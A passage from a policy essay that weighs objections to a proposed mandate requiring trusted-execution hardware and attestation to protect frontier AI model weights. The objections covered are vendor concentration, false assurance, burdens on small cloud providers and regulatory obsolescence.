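Critics can object that a mandate would make AI developers even more dependent on a few chip companies. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that having so few vendors already weakens buyers' bargaining position. A mandate would weaken that position further if only NVIDIA could meet the requirement for the largest jobs. Supporters can reply that a shared requirement would lead buyers to ask for the same features and guarantee rival chipmakers a market for them. Thiergart and colleagues advise developers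 to approach vendors while the vendors are still designing a chip, because these features can't be added later.

This reply is right about the long term, but a developer that has to comply next year can choose only from existing products. The clause helps by requiring protections instead of brands and by allowing temporary exemptions. A regulator should still expect NVIDIA to gain in the first years of a mandate, and should insist on outside review of its firmware in return.

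A second worry is false assurance. Directors, insurers and ministers may see a record of successful attestations and conclude that the weights are safe, although someone with physical access could have forged the attestations. The company might then cut spending on guards or staff vetting. The clause can't prevent this by itself, but a government can reduce the risk by requiring basic security alongside the TEE, requiring separate reports on physical safeguards, and refusing to treat attestation as a complete defence after a theft. Ordinary encryption can also create false confidence, but few people would take that as a reason to store weights unencrypted.

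Small cloud companies have a more concrete complaint. A threshold of 10^26 exempts those that never host a covered model, but it may shut them out of the most profitable work. Mitch and colleagues recommend matching requirements to each company's risk and capacity. These conflict when a small provider holds the same weights as a large one. The EU Code lets smaller developers report in less detail but doesn't reduce their security commitment. A mandate should follow that approach and help small providers with shared tools and testing, since a permanent exemption would show thieves which providers to target.

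Finally, a rule can be out of date by the time it takes effect. A list of chips written in 2024 would have omitted Blackwell's encrypted links, and a minimum firmware version can suddenly become unsafe. Keeping these details in the schedule solves most of the problem, provided the regulator has engineers who can maintain it. The regulator should put ordinary changes out for comment, while emergency changes could take effect immediately and expire after 90 days unless the regulator confirms them. The law itself should expire or come up for renewal after about five years. By then, the secure mode may be so routine that nobody needs to require it, or attacks may have shown that legislators chose the wrong protection.
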